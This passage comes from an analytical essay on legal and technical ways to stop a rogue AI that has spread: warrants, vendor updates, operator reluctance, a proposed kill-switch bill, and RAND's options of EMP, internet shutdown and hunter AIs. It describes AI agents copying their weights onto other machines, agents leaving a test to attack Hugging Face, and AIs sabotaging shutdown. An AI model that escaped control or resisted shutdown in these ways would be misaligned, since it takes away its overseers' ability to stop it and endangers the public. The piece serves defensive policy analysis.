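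The PlugX operation was more cautious than the Emotet one about foreign machines. The French controlled a server that could have sent the delete command to every infected machine that connected to it, but the FBI used it only on American computers, with an American judge's permission. This avoids the problem the German police had, but it leaves machines infected in any country that does not arrange its own permission. If an AI had spread to 100 countries, stopping it this way could take 100 legal decisions, and the copies in the slowest country could reinfect the rest.

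### Whether a warrant would cover an AI

The American rule would probably help against an AI agent that had broken into other people's computers and installed its weights there, as Palisade's agents did in tests. Those computers would count as damaged, and the FBI could seize the intruding software, which in the Exchange and PlugX cases included deleting it.

But the crime behind these warrants requires somebody to send the code knowingly and cause the damage intentionally. If an agent copied itself without human instruction, lawyers could dispute whether anyone had committed that crime. The rule would be no use against someone who willingly ran a dangerous open-weight model on their own computer, because nobody would have damaged the machine. Congress would first have to make running the model illegal.

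A warrant also gives the FBI legal permission but not the technical means to act. The FBI could delete the web shells because it had their passwords, and PlugX because PlugX ran commands sent from its control server. If an AI agent accepted no outside commands, the FBI would have to break into each machine or ask its owner for help.

### What a vendor may do

A software vendor needs no warrant to change its own product. Customers in any country agree to updates when they accept the vendor's terms.

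| Who changes the machine | Who gives permission | What they may change | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| German police, Emotet | German criminal law; a US judge for the FBI's part | Emotet | Over 50,000 machines redirected within three months |
| FBI, Exchange | A US judge | Listed web shells | Hundreds of servers in under a week |
| FBI, PlugX | A US judge | PlugX, on American machines | About 4,258 computers and networks in 128 days |
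| Software vendor | The customer, through a contract | The vendor's own product | Millions of machines in about an hour |

CrowdStrike accidentally showed how fast a vendor can stop its customers' machines when it sent out a faulty update in July 2024. Vendors can act this fast because customers give permission by contract long before an emergency, whereas police have to seek it after one begins. This advance permission also makes critics of a universal switch worry more about vendors than about police, because nobody outside the vendor has to review an update, while a judge reviews the FBI's plan before it touches a machine.

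A contract binds only the people who accepted it, though, so it gives an AI company no rights over a thief's computer. A company might be able to withdraw an open-weight model's licence, but that would only make continued use a breach, not stop it. Permission to maintain a product may not include permission to disable it. A company that used an update to shut down its customers' agents might face claims from customers whose business stopped, unless its terms allowed emergency shutdowns.

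### The operator who does not want to

The provider of a hosted model has the right and the means to stop it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, argues that the provider might still not do it. The board had the power to fire Altman, but it took him back within days because employees and investors had so much to lose.

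According to the blog, shareholders, employees and customers would lose something definite if a company shut down its best model, while everyone else would gain protection from a disaster that might never have happened. OpenAI's senior staff, for example, were about to sell shares at a reported company value of $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have ended the sale. If a shutdown works, there is also no disaster to show that it was necessary.

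Waiting a little longer keeps looking reasonable until the decision has to be made in a hurry. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the launch. By the time forecasters clearly expected a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket.

A reader of the blog objected that people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something seriously wrong, and turned against it when it gave no convincing reason. If so, a company with clear evidence that its AI was dangerous would have an easier time shutting it down. That seems right, but companies usually lack clear evidence early on, when a shutdown would do the most good.

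The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's responders let a test run despite the June alert, but once OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, it halted the main model involved, which must have been expensive. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, but under a government order that left it much less choice. So far, companies have stopped models when the evidence was overwhelming or the law required it, and have hesitated when warnings were ambiguous.

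Second Thoughts also argued that if GPT-4 had gone rogue in 2023, OpenAI staff would have had to switch off several services in many datacentres, persuade Microsoft to switch off its own copies, and find experimental versions that nobody had listed. OpenAI had trouble with the last of these tasks after the Hugging Face attack, when it at first overlooked a saved version of one of its models.

The blog recommends letting an independent body decide when to shut down an AI, much as a range safety officer can destroy a rocket that veers off course. That body would need clear criteria and regular rehearsals, and businesses would need to know that the AI might be switched off. Even then, the blog calls shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan".

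The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would move part of the decision to the government. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took over $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. After an incident such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage or an AI's sabotage of its own shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order. The bill was still in committee in late November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

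The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which somewhat supports Thierer's doubt, reported by Reason, that the government could use such a law "immediately". The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test, although the agents had left the test environment by the time they attacked it.

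### When no one can command the machines

Warrants, contracts and government orders work only if somebody can send the machines a message or cut off what they depend on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Michael Vermeer assesses three options that might work on a global scale when nobody can do either. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and that the United States has to act alone and quickly.

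**A nuclear electromagnetic pulse.** The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce a fast pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components.

Computers indoors would fare better. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field tenfold, and many datacentres may offer similar protection. Field strength also falls off with distance, so one warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

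warheads = (0.10 × 150,000,000 km²) / 100,000 km² = 150

By the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions, and they would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse makes most sense when nobody knows where the AI's copies are, but that is also when it would take the most warheads. A government that knew the locations could cut the power to those datacentres instead. The pulse would wreck power grids and communications that people need to fight the AI, while an AI with shielded machines or backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

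**A global internet shutdown.** This would aim to keep copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- *Routing.* Networks use a shared protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies withdrew those announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
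- *Domain names.* Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. This makes the root servers the easier target. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would fail only after about a day, and a program can skip names altogether, as Emotet did.
- *Cables and exchanges.* Governments could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

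An AI able to break into computers might well find a way around the first two. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, since installed copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet. Banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants would suffer in the meantime. The shutdown would also cut off the defenders' tools. Sinkholes would receive no connections, vendors could not send updates, and chips of the kind Petrie proposes would stop everywhere, including in hospitals, when their licences ran out.

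**Other AI systems.** Vermeer considers two kinds of program that would spread from machine to machine, as the rogue AI had. One, which his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would use up computing power to leave less for the AI. The other would find and delete copies of the AI.

An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would, like its target, need to break into computers and adapt faster than its opponent. An off switch would let people shut down the hunter afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The hunter would have to stay under human control, and the restrictions needed to ensure that might make it too weak to win. Its main advantage would be computing power, because its makers could give it whole datacentres, while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

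Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. They would also be the hardest to authorise. The FBI had to show a judge what its PlugX command would delete and limit it to machines in the United States. No one could promise what a program that rewrote itself as it spread would delete, or that it would stay within one country.

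His pessimism applies to a narrow set of options. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular datacentres, and any that needed long negotiation with other countries. He says that planning with allies before a crisis could make better responses available. He also assumed an AI that could survive without people to maintain its machines, an ability far beyond what Palisade's agents showed. The assessment is strong evidence that governments should not count on stopping such an AI after it has spread, but it gives little indication of how likely that spread is.

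### Deciding who is responsible

Any of these measures would be a terrible mistake if the attacker turned out to be a foreign government, or a few criminals with a rented server. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that tested how officials might handle uncertainty about who is attacking. In four runs, participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president after AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack.

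Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, a government that blamed Beijing might retaliate, while one that blamed a rogue AI would want Beijing's help to find the copies on Chinese computers. Participants therefore put a high value on identifying the attacker quickly. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. This second judgement is weaker evidence, since the scenario specified how far the AI had spread.

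The Hugging Face attack took place under much easier conditions, yet OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had belonged to a company that kept quiet, or to nobody, identifying the source would probably have taken longer.

Removing software through its own channel depends much less on knowing who runs it. The FBI spent years establishing who ran PlugX, but the delete command would have worked whoever it was, and identifying the wrong operator would not have started a war.
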